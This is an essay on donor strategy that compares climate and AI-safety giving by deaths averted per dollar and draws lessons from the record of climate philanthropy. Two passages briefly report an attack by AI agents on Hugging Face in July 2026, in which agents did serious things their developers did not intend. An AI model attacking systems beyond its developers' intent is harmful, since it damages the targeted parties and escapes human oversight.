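| $10 | $35 billion | 1 in 350 million |
| $100 | $350 billion | 1 in 3.5 billion |

For example, if a climate charity avoids a tonne for $1 and an AI safety group removes a basis point for $5 billion, the climate gift is better. At 2.4 °C of warming, the break-even cost of a basis point roughly doubles, which favours AI safety.

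The published estimates happen to make the two gifts nearly equal. At Founders Pledge's central estimate of $0.29 a tonne, the climate gift averts 780 deaths, and at $1 billion a basis point, the AI gift averts 800. With the optimistic figures of $0.03 and $100 million, they avert 7,500 and 8,000. With the pessimistic figures of $5.50 and $20 billion, they avert 41 and 40. But if one cause is given its optimistic figure and the other its pessimistic figure, the gift with the optimistic figure averts almost 200 times as many deaths.

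A narrower comparison slightly favours AI safety. Founders Pledge's discounts for American politics raise the cost from $0.29 to roughly $0.50 to $1.50 a tonne. At that cost, and with 3 °C of warming, a $1 million climate gift averts about 100 to 300 deaths. If a basis point of risk reduction costs between $1 billion and $3.5 billion, the same gift to AI safety averts 230 to 800. The ratio of deaths averted by the AI gift to those averted by the climate gift is therefore between slightly below 1 and about 8, though the inputs on both sides are still doubtful.

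Offsets and other direct projects that cost $10 or more a tonne would beat an AI gift only if a basis point cost at least $35 billion. The highest cost in the table of published figures is $20 billion.

### Future generations and discounting

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If about 130 million babies are born each year, 13 billion people will join the 8 billion alive today over the next century, and 130 billion over the next thousand years. Counting future people equally with those alive today multiplies the value of preventing extinction by 2.6 over a century and by 17 over a thousand years. If $1 billion reduces extinction risk by one basis point, the AI gift would then save 2,100 lives counting the next century, or 13,800 counting the next thousand years.

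These people exist only if humanity also survives later dangers. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year after the present danger passes, humanity lasts about another 100 years on average, and the smaller multiplier is closer to the truth. If the chance is 0.1% a year, humanity lasts about 1,000 years. The case for a very large multiplier depends on the belief, held by many people who work on existential risk, that we live in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through it.

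The same rule should apply to climate. A person who dies in a heatwave might otherwise have had children, and emissions will keep causing deaths after 2100. These additions are small compared with the effect of extinction, because most survivors still have descendants. A donor who cares only about people alive today should also leave out some climate deaths, since many people who will die from heat in the 2080s and 2090s haven't been born yet.

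Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, lowers the climate estimate more than the AI estimate if the danger from AI is near. At 2% a year, a death in 2098 counts about a quarter as much as one today. If climate deaths rise smoothly through the century, the 226 deaths averted at $1 a tonne shrink to about 80. A death from an AI catastrophe in 2041 would count about three quarters as much as one today, so the 800 lives become about 590.

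Yet discounting also shrinks the value of the distant future, which most of the long-term case for AI safety depends on. One commenter in the forum discussion assumed a constant population of 10 billion and valued each year of life at $10,000. Avoiding one basis point is then worth $333 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year, but $100 trillion at 0.01%. Another commenter objected to the constant population and pointed out that even reasonable discount rates give very different answers.

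Deaths also differ in how many years of life are lost. If a climate death takes 10 years from an elderly person on average, and extinction takes 40 years from each person alive, the climate gift at $1 a tonne saves about 2,300 years of life and the AI gift saves 32,000. The AI gift then does 14 times as much good as the climate gift, up from 3.5 times when counting deaths.

### Climate's extreme risks and lesser AI disasters

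Climate change could itself threaten humanity's long-term future. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century, or ten basis points in total.

If the world emits another 3,000 billion tonnes by 2100, or about 40 billion a year, and every tonne carries an equal share of that risk, then a million tonnes account for 0.0000033 basis points of it. Avoiding them would save fewer than three present lives, in addition to the 226 saved by reducing ordinary warming. Extreme risk probably rises faster than temperature, so the last tonnes would add more than an equal share. But even if a million tonnes carried ten times that share, avoiding them would save only about 27 present lives from extreme risk.

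For a donor who cares mainly about humanity's survival, this puts climate work far behind AI safety. At $1 a tonne, removing a basis point of risk through climate work would cost about $300 billion. To match even the $20 billion figure, climate work would have to cost less than seven cents a tonne. If the true risk from climate is ten times Ord's estimate, the threshold rises to 67 cents, which some climate charities might reach.

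Counting disasters that don't cause extinction could change the result for people living now. Suppose an AI grant lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point and the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by three. The second reduction would save another 240,000 lives in expectation, 30% more than the first alone. A grant that prevents smaller disasters could therefore be valuable even to someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible.

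The definition of "existential", by contrast, lowers the estimate. The forum discussion counts any catastrophe that permanently reduces the value of the future by more than half, even if everyone survives it. If only half of the existential risk a grant removes is extinction risk, removing a basis point of existential risk saves 400,000 present lives, and the estimate falls from 800 lives to 400.

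### Small probabilities and the chance of doing harm

If it takes $1 billion to lower the risk by one basis point, a $1 million gift lowers it by 1 in 10 million, so the gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Some donors would rather have a good chance of helping a few people than a tiny chance of helping everyone.

But treating all very small probabilities as zero gives odd results. AI safety giving of $1.85 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 5,400, which most people would take seriously. If that money came from 1,850 donors giving $1 million each, and each ignored their own gift as too small to matter, together they would ignore the whole reduction. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme and then ask what the next gift adds to it.

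Climate advocacy is a gamble too. A $1 million grant that raises the chance of passing a law by one percentage point has a 99% chance of changing nothing. It is still much more likely to make a difference than the AI gift, so a cautious donor can reasonably prefer it. A donor who wants near certainty would do better to fund direct climate projects, though they cost more per tonne.

AI safety work could raise the risk it aims to reduce, such as by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Suppose the 800 lives are a net figure, 1,200 that the work might save minus 400 deaths it might cause. A donor who counts harms double gets a net figure of 400, and one who counts them triple gets zero. Climate work can also do harm, as when a subsidy keeps a coal plant open, so its harms need the same weighting.

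*Longtermism, risk, and extinction* discusses an argument that a sufficiently risk-averse donor who adds up all future happiness and suffering should hasten extinction, because a long future might go very badly. A commenter replies that someone who values only total happiness has no reason to adopt other people's dislike of risk. Few donors will accept the conclusion, but the argument shows that risk aversion doesn't automatically favour survival.

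### Combining moral views

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model for making these assumptions explicit. The organisation, which does research comparing causes, has used the model since May 2026 to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. A donor can use the same approach for climate, which the model doesn't cover yet, although Giving Green's fund is on the list for future review.

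Rethink Priorities simulates each fund's results thousands of times or more, then scores them under several "worldviews". Each worldview sets how much to value a year of life, how much weight to give each of six future periods, and how to treat risk. One sceptical setting gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile. This would lower the score for AI safety, but also for a climate campaign with a 1% chance of changing a law, because all of the campaign's benefit lies above that percentile.

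The next table applies the same idea to two $1 million gifts, one to climate at $1 a tonne and one to AI safety at $1 billion a basis point. It uses the assumptions in the examples above.

| View | Climate | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Every death by 2100 counts equally | 226 lives | 800 lives |
| Benefits lose 2% of their value each year | about 80 lives | about 590 lives |
| Years of life matter, not deaths | 2,300 years | 32,000 years |
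| People born over 1,000 years count equally | 226 lives | 13,800 lives |
| Harms count triple | 226 lives | 0 lives |

A donor who isn't sure which view is right has to combine them. Suppose the donor puts 90% confidence in counting harms triple and 10% in counting people over 1,000 years. Averaging the scores gives 226 lives for climate and 1,380 for AI safety, so all the money would go to AI safety, although the donor mostly believes the view that favours climate. If the donor instead splits the budget in proportion to confidence in each view, $900,000 goes to climate and $100,000 to AI safety. Rethink Priorities takes a weighted average of six such methods because it isn't sure which is best.

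Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities confirmed that giving almost any real weight to effects more than 500 years away produces very large scores for catastrophic-risk funds. At the May launch, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total confidence, gave no weight to anything beyond 100 years in order to limit this effect. Duffy also noted that a highly risk-averse view with a 1% weight on that period might reject some of these funds, because permanently damaging the long-term future would be so bad.

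Attitudes to risk can affect how a donor divides money between causes more than beliefs about AI do. Rethink Priorities cuts the value of work outside AI safety by 40% to allow for the chance that AI makes that work irrelevant. It got this figure by informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% gives AI safety little extra money, partly because long-shot bets still rate poorly under the remaining worldviews.

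An earlier version of the model shows how unstable long-term estimates can be. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that the value of reducing existential risk depended mostly on when humanity would go extinct and how fast it would spread through space. Even with 150,000 simulations, the average switched between positive and negative, and it stabilized only after billions. A hidden correlation between two inputs could be a bigger problem, because if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads rapidly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative.

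Rethink Priorities has received grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview, and its model includes a Longview AI fund. Rethink Priorities discloses this and publishes the model's inputs, so a donor can change them and see how the results change.

### The evidence behind the inputs

Physics and climate records support the step from tonnes to warming. The step from warming to deaths rests on observed deaths at different temperatures, but researchers must project those results onto a hotter and richer world. That projection is uncertain, and Bressler's estimates range from a net fall in deaths to three times his central estimate. The weakest step is from dollars to tonnes, where Founders Pledge's optimistic and pessimistic figures differ by a factor of about 180.

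The AI figures rest mostly on judgement at every step, and nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant to check whether it prevented a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that AI agents can do serious things their developers didn't intend, but we can't infer from it the probability of extinction or how much any grant reduces it. The forum prices in the table of published figures run from $34 million to $20 billion per basis point, a factor of almost 600. They are the opinions of a few people with similar interests who could read one another's answers, so even this range doesn't properly measure the uncertainty.

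A donor should trust a high estimate less when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a donor starts by assuming that a very good charity saves a life for $5,000, or 200 lives per $1 million. For the same amount, the climate estimate is 780 lives and the AI estimate is 8,000. The donor averages each with the starting figure on a logarithmic scale, giving the climate estimate half the weight and the AI estimate only a quarter because its evidence is weaker. The results are about 395 and 500 lives, so AI safety's lead shrinks from about 10 times to about 1.3 times. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the example shows why a donor shouldn't simply choose the larger number.

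Donors can improve the AI estimate by looking at results closer to the grant. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests using intermediate results where trials are impossible. For research on controlling AI, a donor could ask whether any company has adopted the method, what it would have used otherwise, and whether the method still works when independent testers try to defeat it. For a climate campaign, the donor could ask whether officials changed the law because of the campaign and whether emissions then fell. If the AI group can answer its questions with records and the climate group has only a cost per tonne, the AI grant may have the better evidence, even though the step from those results to lives saved remains a guess.

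## What the record of climate funders teaches AI safety funders

Climate funders have been making large strategic bets since 2007, long enough for outsiders to check how some of them turned out. Most AI safety money has been given in the past three years. AI safety donors can learn from climate funders' failures if the causes of those failures also apply to AI.

### The bet on a national carbon cap

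Six American funders, including the Hewlett and Packard foundations, paid the consulting firm California Environmental Associates to work out where climate donations would do the most good. For their report, *Design to Win* (2007), the consultants questioned more than 150 experts and looked for ways to cut the world's yearly emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030, about half of the emissions they expected that year. Their first priority was new coal plants, because each one would run for more than 50 years. They also wanted governments to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap. They counted about $200 million a year in existing climate funding and recommended another $600 million.

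Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation created ClimateWorks the next year to carry out the plan. Hewlett committed $500 million, its largest single grant until then, according to the foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The article *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) puts the three foundations' pledges at more than $1 billion over five years, enough to roughly double yearly giving for climate mitigation. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly for a strategy. It divided the work into a grid of six regions and five sectors, which staff called the "Sudoku", and estimated the possible emission cuts in each of the 30 squares.

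The most important American bet was on a law to cap emissions. In January 2009 the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, published a detailed proposal. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill that June by 219 votes to 212. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote. ClimateWorks had also invested heavily in the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without a binding agreement. Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of ClimateWorks for Hewlett and Packard, called it "a billion-dollar bet that went bust".

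The bill's failure doesn't prove that the funders made a bad bet. The foundations behind the plan gave more than $368 million to climate work between 2008 and 2011, only part of it for the cap. If a cap would have avoided 2 billion tonnes of emissions (an invented figure) and the whole $368 million raised its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the expected cost was $1.84 a tonne, which would have been reasonable. A more useful question is whether the funders could have given the bill a better chance.

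### Two explanations of the defeat

In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that they could. She describes USCAP's strategy as an insider bargain in which companies and environmental groups would agree on the details, and business support would bring in Republican senators. Nobody had organised enough voters to defend the deal. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings, and the bill's supporters had to improvise a response. John McCain, who had repeatedly co-sponsored bills to limit carbon, stopped cooperating. In the end, no Republican senator backed any version of the cap.

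Skocpol compares this with health reform, which the same Congress passed during the same recession. Health reformers bargained with industry too, but they also had a national campaign of left-wing groups. When the health bill nearly died in January 2010, both the negotiators and the campaigners kept pushing. Climate groups split, and after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded that April, groups on the left became more hostile to the compromises the Senate was discussing.

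Even a well-organised public campaign might have fallen short of 60 votes, because Democrats from coal and oil states had strong local reasons to oppose a cap. Skocpol partly acknowledges this weakness in the comparison. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* adds that hardly anyone in politics or journalism foresaw the Tea Party. Funders could still have prepared for determined opposition without predicting its form.

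Matthew Nisbet, who studies communication at Northeastern University, puts more blame on the narrow range of work that funders supported. More than half of the $368 million went to 25 groups, most of them national organisations that specialised in legal and policy analysis. Funders gave little to nuclear power, carbon capture or local organising. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) later examined 2,502 American grants, worth $556.7 million in all, that 19 foundations made from 2011 to 2015.

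| Purpose | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Mobilising the public on climate change | $23.3 million | 4% |
| Engaging conservatives and Republicans | $1.2 million | 0.2% |
| Promoting a carbon tax or cap and trade | $0.7 million | 0.1% |

The foundations had almost completely abandoned the cap. They put more into public mobilisation, $23.3 million, but $18 million of it went to the Nature Conservancy and a joint campaign by large environmental groups. Nisbet writes that 20 organisations still received more than half of all the money. The amounts he lists for them add up to $230.4 million, or 41% of the total, so funding was somewhat less concentrated than he claims.

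Funders accepted much of the criticism. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018), Justin Guay of the Packard Foundation says, "We were too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve." Funders disagreed about the remedy. Jonathan Pershing of Hewlett wanted to work with the centre and the right as well as the left, while the billionaire donor Tom Steyer thought only a progressive coalition that won elections could deliver climate policy.

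Skocpol noticed the same problem in earlier reviews of what went wrong. Supporters of clean technology concluded that it should get more funding, as did advocates for small justice groups about those groups. A donor should be suspicious when people reviewing a failure conclude that funders should give more to the work those people already support.

### Beyond Coal

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign had a narrower goal, closing American coal plants one at a time. It worked with local groups, pressured utilities and state politicians, and filed lawsuits. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charitable organisation, had given it more than $174 million by early 2021.

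Bloomberg Philanthropies says the campaign "successfully retired" 318 of the country's 530 coal plants, twice its original goal of 30% by 2020. The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* has a later count of 390 plants that have closed or may close and 140 still active. These totals include every closure, whatever the cause. Many plants were old, and new pollution rules were making them more expensive to run.

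In *Kicking Ash*, Drake and York (2021) tried to separate the causes, using data on American coal units from 2008 to 2016 and a statistical model that estimates how much each factor shortens a unit's life. A plant usually has several units, and 348 units closed or switched to gas in that period. The figures below come from the study and from *What's really driving coal power's demise*, their summary for a general audience in The Conversation.

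| Factor | Average effect on an affected unit |
|---|---|
| Beyond Coal | Closed 24.4 months earlier |
| Federal rule on pollution that crosses state lines | Closed about 21 months earlier |
| High use of renewable power in the region | Closed about 15 months earlier |
| Low gas prices | No effect found |

Beyond Coal had the largest effect on each coal unit it targeted, but federal regulation had a larger total effect because it reached more units. The pollution rule shortened the lives of the units it affected by a combined 1,170 years, which implies that it affected about 670 units. The campaign's effect was also small compared with what it claimed. A coal unit normally runs for 50 to 60 years, so closing it two years early shortens its life by about 4%.

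The true effect could be smaller still. The Sierra Club may have targeted units that were already likely to close for reasons the model didn't include. The campaign and the regulations also helped each other, since a lawsuit is more threatening when the law is strict. And other coal units replaced 40% of the electricity lost through the closures. Even so, Drake and York estimate that the closures cut carbon dioxide emissions by 104 to 178 million tonnes a year.

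A donor can turn this into a rough cost per tonne. The yearly cut averages 0.3 to 0.5 million tonnes for each of the 348 units, so closing one unit 24.4 months early avoids 0.6 to 1.0 million tonnes. If the campaign targeted half of the units, Bloomberg's $174 million comes to $1 million a unit, or about $1.00 to $1.70 a tonne. If it targeted a quarter of them, the cost doubles. Leaving out the campaign's other donors makes the estimate too low, while counting all the spending up to 2021 but only the closures up to 2016 makes it too high. The result falls within Founders Pledge's range of $0.03 to $5.50 a tonne for the Clean Air Task Force. This is some evidence, based on actual closures instead of a forecast, that advocacy can be this cheap.

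### New money, a major law and its partial repeal

Wealthy individuals began giving much more to climate around 2020. MacKenzie Scott, for example, announced $125 million for climate groups in July 2020. As the money grew, activists demanded more of it and questioned the foundations' preferred policies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change* (2022).

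In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which provided hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies for clean energy. Ackva and colleagues, writing for Founders Pledge, credit civil society groups, whose years of work persuaded politicians and companies that the future economy would have to emit less carbon. They don't estimate how much of that credit belongs to donors.

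In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed most of the tax credits for wind, solar power and electric cars. It kept those for clean manufacturing and for sources such as nuclear power that can run at any hour. Ackva and colleagues trace the damage to three failures:

- Funders supported too little work outside progressive circles. The groups behind the act concentrated on Democrats, so Republicans had no stake in defending it.
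- Large environmental groups took the wrong side in the dispute over permits. They opposed deals to speed up approval of energy projects because the deals would also have helped some fossil fuel projects. Clean energy companies therefore built less before the repeal, and fewer communities had jobs to protect.
- Funders mistook a brief surge of attention for lasting public support. Even in the European Union, only about a third of voters would accept an extra cost of €100 a month for climate action.

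The evidence for the first criticism is mixed. The cap-and-trade campaign courted Republicans but won none of their votes in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act relied on Democrats and became law, and about half of its provisions and funding remain. Half of a very large law may be worth more than a bipartisan bill that never passes. But the repeal supports Founders Pledge's view, because the credits that survived were mostly for technologies that Republicans liked. Growing electricity demand from data centres also helped those technologies, so Republican support probably isn't the whole explanation.

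The third criticism has stronger evidence. Republican states received most of the benefits of the tax credits, and many campaigners expected the factories and jobs there to protect the credits. But those states' representatives voted for cuts, and companies that stood to lose often didn't lobby. Spending in a district evidently doesn't protect a policy unless someone organises the people who gain from it, which agrees with Skocpol's diagnosis of what went wrong in 2010.

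Founders Pledge, which itself funds conservative climate groups, admits that it reacted slowly. In 2021 it warned of a political reversal, but it didn't start spending heavily to address that risk until 2023, after the best years for passing climate laws.

### Which lessons carry over to AI safety

Spreading bets matters at least as much for AI safety. The 19 foundations in Nisbet's data had an effective number of funders of about 11, compared with about three for AI safety in 2026. The 11 may be too high, because two of the 19 mostly pass on other foundations' money. But having many funders didn't guarantee a variety of strategies. Nine climate funders had backed *Design to Win*, so a flaw in that plan affected them all. AI safety donors who follow the same few advisers could make the same mistake.

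Coefficient Giving uses its own budget to hedge against uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there to plan for the possibility that AI transforms society within a few years. The other AI teams organise their work by subject and prepare for both fast and slow progress. This protects against a wrong forecast, but less well against a problem that the whole organisation overlooks.

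Making many small grants also has a drawback, because each one takes staff time. The European Climate Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists more than 600 partners and an average grant of €118,000. Coefficient Giving, which is already short of staff, would need to make more than a thousand grants of that size to spend what it gave Resolution. A few large grants to organisations with different strategies would provide much of the same protection with far less work.

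Building support in more than one party probably matters for AI safety too, though there is little evidence of what AI safety funders are doing about it. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but there seems to be no published breakdown of AI policy grants by political leaning. McCain's retreat is a warning for donors who fund the conservative groups that Good Ventures won't. Relying on a few sympathetic politicians is risky because they can change their minds when their voters do, so a donor should look for groups that already have members or a following in the party the donor hopes to influence.

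Preparing for policy windows means doing the work before an event draws people's attention. Skocpol doubts some environmentalists' view that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill could have set off mass protests for stronger climate policy, because nobody had spent the months before the spill organising them. AI safety funders were better prepared on the technical side when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving already supported Redwood Research, which had experienced staff ready to help investigate.

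After an attack, an investigation can explain what happened, but someone must already have drafted a law to prevent the next one, tested it with officials and found legislators to sponsor it. European climate groups also prepare for hostile publicity. When critics blamed renewable power for the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the European Climate Foundation's partners brought expert analysis into the debate. Investigators later blamed failures in voltage control. An AI safety group could similarly rehearse its response to a false claim about an AI accident.

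A donor planning for policy reversals should first ask which gains a later government could undo. Congress could end a tax credit with one vote, but it can't easily bring back a coal plant that a utility has demolished. In AI safety, published research, trained specialists and security built into a data centre should outlast a change of government, but a company's voluntary promise or an agency's testing programme may not. A donor can still support such promises and programmes, but should value them knowing they may last only a few years. The donor should also include money in the original budget for defending a policy after it passes.

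After Donald Trump's first election victory, many national climate foundations also shifted from federal policy to building movements, and some turned to the states, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Urged to Stay Focused on Climate Change* describes. State laws can sustain progress when the national government is hostile. For AI safety, this works only if the state is large enough, or home to enough AI companies, that developers follow its rules everywhere.

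Of the lessons from climate funders, publishing evaluations would cost AI safety funders the least. Peterson's 64-page study of ClimateWorks was unusually frank, but the public saw its conclusions only after WikiLeaks published emails from the account of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member. By 2018, The Chronicle of Philanthropy had found almost no other published assessments by climate funders, so new donors were entering the field without access to what earlier donors had learned.

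AI safety funders could easily repeat this. Coefficient Giving describes its spending as only a proxy for progress, but its shorter grant investigations may leave less written reasoning to check later. Coefficient Giving could ask each large grantee for two or three predictions at the start of a grant, such as how many companies will adopt a method by 2028, and publish the results, including the failures. A donor's $1 million would equal 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, but could pay for several independent studies of grants from 2023 and 2024.

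### Where the analogy fails

Climate funders had time to recover from failure. ClimateWorks hired a new chief executive in 2012 and changed its strategy, and the Inflation Reduction Act passed twelve years after the cap-and-trade bill failed. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may, AI safety funders may get only one serious attempt at a major law. They would then have to try several approaches at once instead of learning from each in turn, and judge projects on early signs of success. If AI progresses more slowly, the climate experience is a better guide.

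Climate policy involves far more decision-makers than AI safety does. *Design to Win* focused on the United States, the European Union, China and India, and on five sectors in which thousands of companies make their own choices, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Private negotiation failed badly in the Senate, but it might work better in AI, where a few executives can change what their companies do. However, one company's refusal could undo an agreement among the rest, whereas a single utility that kept burning coal hardly affected total emissions.

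The small number of companies also makes results harder to measure. Drake and York could compare hundreds of coal units, each with a known closing date. Evaluators can't do the same with five or six AI developers, which are all exposed to the same research and news. They will have to rely on documents and interviews, which give weaker evidence about cause and effect.

Climate and AI safety philanthropy differ most in where their money comes from. Climate campaigners faced well-funded opponents. According to Nisbet, libertarian foundations gave more than $550 million during the 2000s to groups that opposed most government regulation. But the main climate donors stood to lose little money if fossil fuel companies did badly. Bloomberg made his fortune in financial data, so he could fund Beyond Coal's campaign to close coal plants without hurting his own business. If shareholders in AI companies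 come to provide most AI safety money, a campaign as confrontational as Beyond Coal may struggle to find a large donor.
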